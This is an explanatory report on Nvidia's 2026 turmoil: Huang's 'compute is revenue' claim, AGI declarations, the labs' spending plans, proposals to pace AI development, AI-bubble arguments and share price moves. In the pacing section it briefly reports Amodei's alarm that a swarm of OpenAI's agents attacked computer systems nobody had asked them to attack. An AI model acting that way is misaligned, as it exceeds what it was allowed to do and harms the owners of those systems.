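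Nvidia told the SEC that it had found a "material weakness", a flaw in its financial controls serious enough that a large error in its accounts could go unnoticed. It said that senior managers had set a poor example and had not reported relationships as company policy required. Investors can therefore no longer rely on the opinion of its auditor, PwC, that the controls were sound, according to Dina's *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (2026). Nvidia said it had found no resulting errors in the statements it had already published, according to Open Magazine's *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Filing as Huang Inquiry Uncovers Financial Control Weaknesses* (2026).

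The weakness became known during an investigation that Nvidia's independent directors opened on 8 November. They are examining whether Huang's relationship with a former executive of the company Megaspeed broke the law or Nvidia's policies. They have widened the investigation to cover export controls, a former head of sales and Huang's relationships with employees. Huang had resigned as chief executive but was back in the post when he testified to the Senate on 3 December.

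Most of this isn't directly related to how Nvidia finances its customers. The part most closely related to its revenue is Nvidia's review of whether certain shipments of export-controlled chips to Taiwan followed US rules and whether it accounted for them correctly, according to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026). Customers headquartered in Taiwan provided $27.0 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the August quarter, but that total covers far more than the shipments under review.

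The SEC was also inquiring into Nvidia's accounting in November 2026. The exact subject of the inquiry was not public, and nothing public tied it to the guarantees or the investments in labs. An inquiry is not a finding of wrongdoing. As of 5 December, Nvidia had not filed its quarterly report but planned to do so within the five-day extension that the rules allow.

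## Does the case depend on a future milestone such as AGI?

Huang called AI milestones "kind of senseless at this point" in response to a question about future demand on Nvidia's August call. Ben Reitzes had said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself, was apparently going very well at Anthropic and OpenAI, and that OpenAI thought it could reach AGI by the end of the year. He asked whether demand would "inflect further" when these things happened.

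Huang said it would, but his reason was the spread of agents. He believed agents had overtaken people as the main users of AI within the past month. Nvidia had about 40,000 employees, and he expected it to have 400,000 or even 4 million agents running day and night. He then argued that self-improvement and AGI had both already arrived in a modest form. An agent can look back on a finished task and update its written instructions, which he described as a coarse kind of self-improvement. And for many tasks, he said, "we could say that we've already achieved AGI".

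An agent with better instructions still runs on the same model, so this isn't what Reitzes meant by self-improvement. The two kinds of improvement could affect demand for compute in opposite ways. A lab whose AI could design its own successor would want a lot more compute for research, whereas an agent that has learned a shortcut may need fewer tokens for the same job.

### Huang's record on AGI

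Eleven days after the call, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he was congratulating OpenAI on its new model, GPT-6 Astra. He added that OpenAI had trained it on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more would soon come online.

OpenAI was more cautious about its own model, Astra. Brockman told reporters he thought the company had reached AGI but left them to decide, and OpenAI listed test results in its official launch posts without using the term. The ARC Prize foundation, which runs one of those tests, scored Astra at 99.9% when it ran with OpenAI's software and 62.7% when it ran with the foundation's standard software. The foundation said it was not claiming AGI.

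Huang had already made the claim in March. When the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how far away AGI was, he replied, "I think it's now," according to *Jensen Huang Says AGI Is Here and It Can Run Companies Too* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts the March statement as his second declaration and the September post as his third, so her count omits the qualified version he gave in August.

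These statements are hard to reconcile into one view of the technology, but they all imply that customers have no reason to wait for AGI before ordering chips, either because it has arrived or because it doesn't matter. Nvidia had also invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, so it stood to gain from a favourable view of Astra through both its chip sales and its stake in OpenAI.

Investors seem to have cared more about the model than the label. On the first trading day after the post, Nvidia's shares fell 2% and CoreWeave's rose 15%. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the companies most dependent on OpenAI had gained because Astra put OpenAI back in the lead.

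### How far apart the definitions are

In the March interview, Fridman defined AGI as an AI that could create a company worth $1 billion. Roytburg wrongly attributes this definition to Huang. Huang pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company must last, so an app that was hugely popular for a few months might be enough.

Brockman used OpenAI's definition of AGI, which The Next Web describes as systems generally smarter than humans. A third, widely cited definition requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, turned this into a list of ten tests, such as laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours.

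These definitions test different abilities, so they can't be ranked from easy to hard. Most well-educated adults understand jokes but could never build a billion-dollar company, and a program that made a fortune in trading might not understand jokes. The economist Basil Halperin says AI has "absolutely" not reached the standard of an educated adult. When he asked GPT-5.6 to move his old playlists to another music service, it succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

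Huang is therefore right that today's business doesn't need the AGI label. A company that pays an agent to fix software only has to know whether the repair is worth the price. Anthropic's $17.0 billion of quarterly revenue is the same whether or not Claude counts as AGI, and an investor who waits for an agreed definition may never get one. But Reitzes wanted to know how much AI customers will buy in later years, and that depends on what AI will be able to do then.

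### What the spending plans assume

OpenAI's plans indicate how much growth the industry is counting on. Its 12 gigawatts of existing and planned Nvidia machines, with deployments running through 2030, would cost about $151 billion a year at $12.6 billion per gigawatt. That is three times its annualised revenue of $50 billion in November 2026.

| What revenue would have to do by the end of 2030 | Revenue needed | Growth needed each year |
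|---|---|---|
| Cover the machines and their electricity | $151 billion | 32% |
| Keep compute at 58% of revenue, as at Anthropic in the third quarter | $261 billion | 51% |

The bill could be smaller, because not all of these machines are new or firmly ordered. It could also be larger, because OpenAI will need data centres for the chips it is designing itself. Growth of 51% a year would be much slower than in 2025, when OpenAI's revenue more than tripled. But in the fourth year it would have to add about $88 billion in revenue, far more than its total annual revenue now.

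OpenAI could in principle find the additional $211 billion or so a year it needs without AGI. It would bring in that much if companies spent as much on each of 2.4 million employees as the top 1% of businesses on Ramp do, or if about 880 million new subscribers paid $20 a month. Either would be difficult with AI as it is used today. The average gains in Chen and Stratton's study were far too small to justify such heavy spending, and ChatGPT has only a little over a billion weekly users, many of whom pay nothing.

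A rough calculation for the whole economy gives a similar answer. Roytburg reports that the hyperscalers' capital expenditure is about 2% of GDP a year. She describes a survey Halperin helped to run, in which most groups expected AI to add about half a percentage point to economic growth. If AI did so every year, output would be about 2% higher after four years. If the hyperscalers divide their spending as Alphabet does, depreciation on four years of data centres would by then be about 1% of GDP a year. AI companies and their suppliers would have to collect half of the gain in output to cover that depreciation.

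The gain British companies report, 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year, would add up to less than 1% after four years. Even if the sellers of AI collected the whole gain, it wouldn't cover the depreciation. The comparison is a little unfair to the hyperscalers, which sell to the whole world and would have built some of these data centres anyway. But they also plan to raise their spending by more than 60% in 2027. It seems that the plans don't require AGI, but do require AI to become several times more valuable to the economy than companies have found it so far.

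The labs expect much more than that. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic told investors it saw a potential market of more than $30 trillion, a claim that Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes as boasting. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks "a country of geniuses in a data center" is a few years away. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *We are near the end of the exponential*, he discussed whether Anthropic was buying too little compute given this belief.

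The commitments are small compared with the forecasts. Anthropic would need $200 billion a year in the late 2020s to cover its commitments, which is less than 1% of $30 trillion. Even if Amodei is badly wrong about the geniuses, Anthropic could still pay its bills as long as its sales keep growing about as fast as it expects.

Bond investors don't seem to be counting on AGI either. Halperin argues that much faster economic growth would raise real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Real rates have risen since 2021, and he attributes part of this to the hyperscalers' spending, but they are still far below the roughly 10% that the labs' boldest growth forecasts would imply. Reaching AGI could also make data centres more expensive to finance. If the rate on a $60 billion loan, repaid over five years, rose from 6% to 10%,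 annual interest would rise by about $1.6 billion on average.

### The proposals to slow down

Progress could slow because researchers run out of good ideas. In the autumn of 2026, several industry leaders also proposed slowing it on purpose. That September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that companies needed more time to make it safe. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

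Amodei's plan has three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and Altman and Musk responded favourably. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already predicted, on the day Huang announced AGI, that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace.

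On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei still considers a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable".

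### What it costs to pause training

"Compute is revenue" is not literally true of all a lab's compute, because pausing training affects sales very differently from switching off the same number of machines that serve customers. If Anthropic had stopped serving customers for six weeks in the third quarter, it would have lost about $7.8 billion in sales. Delaying a training run for six weeks loses no sales during those weeks, and could even add some if the lab let waiting customers use the machines.

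The direct cost is small too. If the next model needs no more computing than most of the Claude models of 2026, Anthropic could waste at most about $140 million by leaving the machines idle. If it instead used them to serve customers, and earned as much per dollar of compute as in the third quarter, it would bring in about $240 million.

The larger cost comes later, when the new model goes on sale six weeks late. If new models caused all of Anthropic's growth, and that growth continued at the third quarter's rate of 47%, a six-week delay would leave revenue about 16% lower at any later date than it would otherwise have been. At the third quarter's level, that is $2.8 billion a quarter. This is an upper limit, because customers also find new uses for old models and a lab can sometimes make up lost time.

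A delay does a lab more commercial harm when its rivals keep working. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A lab with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it. Labs therefore have a commercial reason to act together, since each loses few customers by waiting if its competitors also wait. Amodei thinks a coordinated slowdown could avoid sacrificing commercial advantage, but he warns that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. The slowdown also wouldn't bind Chinese labs, which he estimates are no more than 6 to 12 months behind in most cases.

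Some critics doubt that safety is the only motive. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that a costly race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it has sometimes done so, but not always.

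A long pause would at first make a lab more profitable. If half of Anthropic's compute bill goes on training and research, stopping both would have saved about $5 billion in the third quarter and turned its small operating loss into a profit of more than $4 billion. But a price cut of 29% would have cancelled the saving, and the average price on Ramp fell by more than that between March and September. If competitors kept improving their models, a lab with no new model would probably have to cut its prices within months. If everyone stopped, prices might fall less, and revenue could keep growing for some time because most companies still use little AI.

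Anthropic has also paused some model launches. It has already paid to train those models but can't sell them yet, so the compute has produced better models but no revenue.

### Why Nvidia has more to lose

Huang opposed Amodei's proposal to slow AI development. At a conference in San Francisco on 15 September, where Amodei repeated the proposal, Huang advised people to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). He told CBS News that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products, as Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* reports. Weeks earlier he had said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control, but he later put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).

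He may well believe this, but a slowdown would also hurt Nvidia more than its customers. AI companies earn money from all the machines they have, while Nvidia earns it mainly by selling new ones. If AI companies run 10 gigawatts of machines, replace 2 every year and want 50% more capacity, they order 7 gigawatts. If they want only 25% more, they order 4.5, and Nvidia's sales to them fall by 36% even though their capacity still grows.

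## Does Huang's claim answer those who see an AI bubble?

People who call AI a bubble can mean that AI does too little to be worth its cost, that companies are building more data centres than customers will pay for, or that investors have paid too much for AI shares and lent too freely to AI companies. Economists usually reserve the word for prices far above what an asset will earn, so a bubble can form around even a very useful product.

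Suppose a data centre costs $60 billion to build and for five years brings in $15 billion a year after running costs. It brings in $75 billion in total, so its builder makes $15 billion. If rivals build too many data centres and the yearly income falls to $10 billion, the builder loses $10 billion. If the income stays at $15 billion but investors buy the data centre at the start for $90 billion, the builder makes $30 billion and the investors lose $15 billion.

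| Charge | In the example | Would "compute is revenue" answer it, if true? |
|---|---|---|
| AI is of little use | Nobody pays for the output | Yes, if users pay out of their own money and keep paying |
| Companies build too much | Income falls to $10 billion a year | Only if the revenue covers the full cost of the next data centre |
| Investors pay too much | They pay $90 billion for $75 billion | No |

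An overbuilt data centre can still earn revenue every year, so revenue alone doesn't answer the charge of overbuilding. Only the payback in under a year that Huang claimed would answer it, and his customers' accounts don't support that claim. Nothing he says about compute can answer the charge that shares are overpriced, because their prices may already assume that he is right.

### Railways in the 1840s

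British investors in the 1840s were right about railways, but many still lost most of their money. Between 1844 and 1847 Parliament approved roughly 9,000 miles of new line, and companies never built about a third of it. By 1850 trains ran on about 6,100 miles, up from 2,400 five years earlier, and passenger numbers had more than doubled. Yet railway shares had lost about two thirds of their value since their peak in 1845.

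Receipts roughly doubled over those five years while the network grew two and a half times, so average receipts per mile fell by about a fifth. Companies had built many of the best routes first, and later lines often served smaller towns or took passengers from existing lines. A promoter who said that "track is revenue" would still have been correct, since almost every new line brought in some fares.

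Many shareholders had paid only a deposit and owed the rest whenever the company called for it. They had to find more cash for construction while their shares were falling. The AI industry's purchase commitments could work similarly, because Anthropic and Alphabet have each promised to spend around $900 billion, much of it years from now.

Railways lasted for generations, so a line that opened too early could still become profitable. A GPU that sits idle for three years has lost much of its useful life. But a company can stop ordering chips more easily than it can abandon a half-built railway, so an AI glut might end sooner. The comparison shows that a technology this useful can still ruin the people who fund it, though it isn't evidence that AI is overbuilt.

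### What the sceptics argue

Few prominent sceptics in 2026 say that AI is useless. The technology writer Ed Zitron comes closest. He has argued for years that language models are too unreliable to take over much work and that the companies selling them have no good route to profit. OpenAI's losses support his view. Anthropic's accounts are harder for him to explain, and several more quarters of operating profit after training costs would give him good reason to change his mind.

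Burry's argument about depreciation concerns the buyers' profits, but he also thinks they are building too much. In late 2025 he called "supply-side gluttony" the cardinal sign of a bubble and compared Nvidia with Cisco, which sold much of the equipment for the internet boom of the 1990s. If he is right, capacity will outrun demand and old chips will soon earn very little. Rents for older chips rose in 2026, which counts against him so far. If those rents stayed high after the shortage of new chips ended, he would have to give up most of his case.

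Howard Marks, co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree, is less certain. In his memo *Is It a Bubble?* (December 2025), he accepted that AI could transform the economy and that bubbles have often paid for the early building of important technologies. He worried mainly about debt. A shareholder who bets on an unpredictable technology can make many times their stake, but a lender can earn only the interest and may lose the loan. Long contracts with customers who can clearly afford them would reassure someone with this view, but a guarantee from Nvidia would be only as reassuring as Nvidia's own credit.

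### The central banks

Central banks and international institutions mainly worry about what would happen to everyone else if AI investors were wrong. In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said the AI boom could end in a bust like that of 2000. He thought such a bust was unlikely to cause a financial crisis because companies were not paying for the boom with debt.

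That reassurance has weakened. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, described a shift from cash to borrowing in *Financing the AI boom* in January 2026. It also noted that lenders were charging AI companies about as much as they charged other borrowers, although investors had priced AI shares for exceptional growth. It suggested that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating the profits.

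The Bank of England has followed the same trend. In July it named AI as a growing source of financial risk, alongside high share prices and risky corporate lending (The News International, *Bank of England warns AI poses growing threat to financial stability*, 2026). In its November report, it expected the hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as the year before and about 8% of all investment-grade corporate bond borrowing (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). That equals nearly 40% of what the five largest hyperscalers expected to spend on long-lived assets in 2026.

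The November report came out after AI shares had fallen a long way. 信報財經新聞's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026) reports that the Bank still considered valuations high on some measures and heavily dependent on technology companies earning the AI profits that markets expected. The Bank also described the lending as increasingly complex, circular and opaque, so trouble in one part could spread more easily to another.

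None of this means the Bank thinks AI is a bubble. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, said that AI investment was helping Britain's economy hold up better than expected. He saw a risk to financial stability if markets overvalued the returns, if profits came late or if the public lost trust in AI, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). Late profits alone would cause trouble even if Huang were eventually proved right, because borrowers have to repay their bonds on time. The Bank would have less to worry about if the hyperscalers went back to paying for data centres out of their own cash, or if lenders could see who would bear the losses.

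### Forecasts that were too low

People who doubt there is a bubble can point out that most forecasters have underestimated AI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

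Todd's own forecasts were also too cautious, although he was more optimistic than most. He predicted that the best model would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. AI experts' forecasts were more accurate than those of superforecasters and the public, but they too underestimated progress.

This is strong evidence against the claim that AI is useless, and against the prediction that its sales would stall in 2025. Even after OpenAI's weak autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic were together taking in about $130 billion a year, if Sacra's October estimate for Anthropic is right. That is about 44% more than the superforecasters expected.

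Revenue that beats superforecasters' predictions is weaker evidence against overbuilding, because company leaders decide how many data centres to build, and Todd found that they had been slightly too optimistic. If a lab rents enough machines to support $60 billion of sales but sells only $50 billion, it has rented too many, even if outsiders had expected $30 billion. OpenAI's shortfall against its own fourth-quarter target is therefore more relevant to overbuilding than its success against other people's forecasts.

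Todd's record of surprises gives investors good reason to distrust confident predictions that AI demand is about to peak. That reason would be much weaker if the labs' combined revenue stopped growing for several quarters while their models kept improving, because forecasters would then have been right to doubt that sales would keep growing, even though they had underestimated the technology.

### How investors received the August statement

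The August results pleased investors but did not settle their doubts. *Nvidia doubles its revenue as demand for AI chips accelerate* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that Nvidia's shares rose more than 4% in after-hours trading. The company forecast revenue growth of 70% in fiscal 2028, far above the 44% analysts had expected. But the shares had risen only 13% since the start of the year, while quarterly revenue had more than doubled in 12 months.

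Jacob Bourne, an analyst at the research firm eMarketer, said that even extraordinary growth could disappoint investors as they looked harder at AI spending and how companies paid for it. His remark also applies to Huang's slogan, because by August few shareholders doubted that Nvidia could sell chips, but many wanted to know whether the buyers could afford to keep buying them.

Estrada (2026) was much more impressed. In *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from customers beyond hyperscalers*, she called the results the toughest rebuttal yet to those who saw a bubble. She put more weight on Kress's figures than on Huang's slogan. Kress said that Nvidia was becoming less dependent on a few cloud companies, and that nearly 20 young AI companies each had annualised revenue above $1 billion, up from 13 at the end of 2025.

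Those companies' sales are better evidence than Nvidia's that AI is useful, though some may come from other start-ups spending investors' money. Selling to more kinds of customer doesn't protect Nvidia much if many of them ultimately depend on the same few labs.

Dan Ives, an investment manager who has long been enthusiastic about technology shares, told Estrada that this was a "masterpiece quarter" and that AI was earning money sooner than people had expected. But he also said that the problem of debt and high interest rates was "not going away". Ives and Kress would have reason to reconsider if large customers cancelled orders or if rents for new chips fell while machines stood idle.

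### From a record to $125.53

Nvidia's shares kept rising for another six weeks. They reached a record of about $243 on 6 October, according to Inquisitr, and then fell for seven weeks in a row.

| 2026 | Event | Nvidia's shares |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August | Huang says "compute is revenue" | About $211 at the close |
| 6 October | Record high | About $243 |
| End of October | Investors worry about AI spending | About $215 |
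| 12 November | Huang resigns | Falling |
| 17 November | Third-quarter results | Up more than 4% after hours |
| 19 November | Anthropic goes public | About $146 at the close |
| 20 November | Reuters reports on the SEC inquiry | $125.53, down 14% |
| 23 November | Huang returns | Up more than 30% |
| 24 November | Doubts return | Down about 8% |
| 4 December | OpenAI's shortfall and Nvidia's late filing | About $135, down 7.8% |

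(Several of these prices are estimates from the percentage changes that news reports gave.)

CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair* (2026) reported that Huang resigned with immediate effect on 12 November. Investors had to weigh both a US inquiry into a relationship of his with possible consequences for national security and the loss of the person most closely identified with Nvidia's success. Kress took over as interim chief executive and reported the third-quarter results five days later.

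Nvidia's results were excellent by ordinary standards. Revenue was $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier and above the $109.1 billion analysts had expected. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of it. The company forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the fourth quarter, also above analysts' expectations, although quarter-on-quarter growth would slow from 20% to 12%.

Investors had wondered whether Nvidia would drop its forecast for fiscal 2028, according to Wheatley. Kress raised it from 70% growth to 75% and said it was "business as usual". The shares rose after hours, as they had in August. On the same call, Harvey Jones, who chairs the board, insisted that the directors did not intend to bring Huang back.

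Anthropic's first day of trading, on 19 November, also went well. The company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, raising roughly $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives the previous record as the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. Anthropic's shares closed just above $97, up 17%. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) notes that the main US share indexes fell to seven-month lows the same day because of worries about AI.

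Altman told Semafor that week that demand for AI shares far outstripped supply. This was probably true of Anthropic's shares, but investors also rush to buy shares in a bubble, and their demand is not evidence of how many tokens people will buy.

The next day Nvidia had its steepest fall since January 2025 and ended its worst week since the financial crisis of 2008. Reuters had reported that the SEC was examining possible accounting issues at the company. The shares closed at $125.53, and Nvidia had lost about $2.7 trillion in market value since October, according to *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe* (Ma, 2026).

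Nvidia's shares were now about 40% cheaper than on the day of Huang's August statement, although the company had since beaten its revenue forecast and raised its outlook for fiscal 2028. Investors must therefore have become more pessimistic about the years after fiscal 2028, less trusting of the company, or more reluctant to own risky shares in general.

### Huang's return

On 23 November Nvidia announced that its board had voted unanimously to reinstate Huang. The directors said they were satisfied with his candour and that, after hearing from senior US officials, they saw no risk to national security. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Peck, 2026) reports that President Trump had urged the board to bring him back. The independent directors' investigation continued.

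Before the market opened, Nvidia's shares were up 31% and the Nasdaq 100 index of large companies was up 7.2%, according to *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, stock jumps 30% premarket* (2026). Nvidia's shares fell again the next day, which AFP's *Huang’s Return Fails to Ease Doubts as Nvidia Shares Slide* (2026) attributed to the investigations and to doubts about the AI investment boom.

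Technology shares in general were still recovering on 1 December, dpa-AFX's *Aktien New York Schluss* (2026) reported. Two days later, Nvidia's shares recovered most of an early loss while Huang answered senators' questions, according to Euronews' *What’s next for Nvidia after Jensen Huang’s Senate grilling?* (2026).

The recovery ended on 4 December, with the news of OpenAI's flat revenue and Nvidia's late filing. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reported that Nvidia fell 7.81% that day and the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.37%. Nvidia ended the week almost 45% below its record but slightly above its November low.

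Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI insiders largely blamed the flattening on the disappointing reception of the company's new model, GPT-6.2. If that was the main cause, the flat revenue does little to support sceptics, who need evidence that customers have reached the limit of what they will spend on AI.

### Were the shares too expensive?

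A common way to judge a share price is to divide it by the company's yearly profit per share. In March 2000, Cisco's share price was more than 100 times its profit per share. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia's was about 10 times the profit per share that analysts expected over the following year, compared with 16 times for the chipmaker Broadcom and 26 for AMD, according to *Jensen Huang Testifies Before Congress With NVIDIA Down 31% in a Month* (Jadeja, 2026).

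Nvidia's record share price in October was only about 16 times the same expected earnings, which is not obviously a bubble price for a company whose sales had doubled in a year. But it would have been far too high if those earnings were a temporary product of overbuilding. If Nvidia's profit falls to half the expected level once its customers have enough machines, someone who bought at that price will have paid 32 times the lower earnings. Whether Nvidia is overpriced therefore depends almost entirely on whether its customers are overbuilding.

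Anthropic's share price depends much more on growth than Nvidia's does. Landymore puts Anthropic's value at $1.5 trillion at the $83 offer price, which implies about $1.75 trillion at the first day's close. That is about 22 times the annualised revenue Sacra estimated for October. Nvidia's value on 20 November was between six and seven times its annualised revenue. Nvidia also keeps about two thirds of its revenue as operating profit, while Anthropic roughly breaks even.

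If Anthropic eventually kept 25% of its revenue as profit and investors valued it at 20 times that profit, it would need about $350 billion in yearly revenue to be worth $1.75 trillion. Its revenue would have to more than quadruple for investors who bought at $97 just to break even. That is possible given how fast it has grown, but those investors could lose money even if "compute is revenue" is true of every machine Anthropic rents.

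### Several causes at once

Nvidia's shares lost about $118 between their October record and 20 November. They had lost about $28 of that, nearly a quarter, by the end of October, before the reports about Huang. Doubts about AI spending are the most likely reason for that early fall, since Alphabet's shares also had their largest one-day fall ever after its October results.

The share price fell another $69 between then and 19 November. In those three weeks investors learned about Huang's conduct and his resignation, the US government restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips, and worries about AI pulled down the wider market. The $69 is the largest part of the fall, and nobody can confidently divide it between these causes. The price fell the last $20 on the day of the Reuters report about the SEC.

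The rebound on 23 November suggests that Huang's absence caused much of the fall. His return added about $38 to Nvidia's share price in a day, a third of what the shares had lost, although there was no new information about AI companies' profits. But other shares rose too. Even if Nvidia made up a tenth of the Nasdaq 100, its jump would explain only about 3 percentage points of the index's 7.2% rise. Some investors may have taken Washington's support for Huang as support for the whole industry, and others may have decided that the earlier selling had gone too far.

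Doubts about AI seem to have mattered more than Nvidia's own troubles on 4 December. *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that, with an hour of trading left, Nvidia and Broadcom were both down 8.1% and AMD was down 7.8%. Nvidia's late filing can't directly explain why its competitors fell about as far. In Tokyo, shares of SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss. That session ended in the middle of the night in New York, most likely before news of the late filing. The Associated Press wrote that concern about the industry went "much deeper" than Huang, to whether AI could produce enough profit and productivity to justify the investment.

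Higher interest rates also reduce the price of any company whose profits lie far in the future, even if nobody has changed their mind about AI. A profit of $100 in ten years is worth about $61 today at an interest rate of 5%, and $56 at 6%. The US government was paying about 5% to borrow for ten years, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its main rate the following week.

For these reasons, the fall is weak evidence that sceptics were right about AI, and the rebound is equally weak evidence for Huang. Share prices reflect what investors expect, and these investors were trying to judge a technology, a chief executive and a set of accounts all at once. Rents for older chips, the labs' operating results and the hyperscalers' cash flow are more direct evidence of whether compute pays.

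Nvidia's leadership problems could still hurt AI investment as a whole. In late November S&P put Nvidia's credit rating on watch for a possible downgrade, because it thought Huang's departure and return had exposed weaknesses in management and board oversight. A lower rating would make Nvidia's guarantees less valuable to the lenders who finance neoclouds and labs. Some data centres might then cost more to finance or not go ahead, even if demand for AI had not changed.

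The late filing may matter much less. Luria, the D.A. Davidson analyst, thought Nvidia most likely needed time to add disclosures after Huang's testimony, in which case the delay would not be material. He said investors would worry more if the company had to restate earlier results, which could also change its outlook. A restatement of past sales would directly affect the evidence for Huang's claim, since he most often starts from Nvidia's reported revenue.
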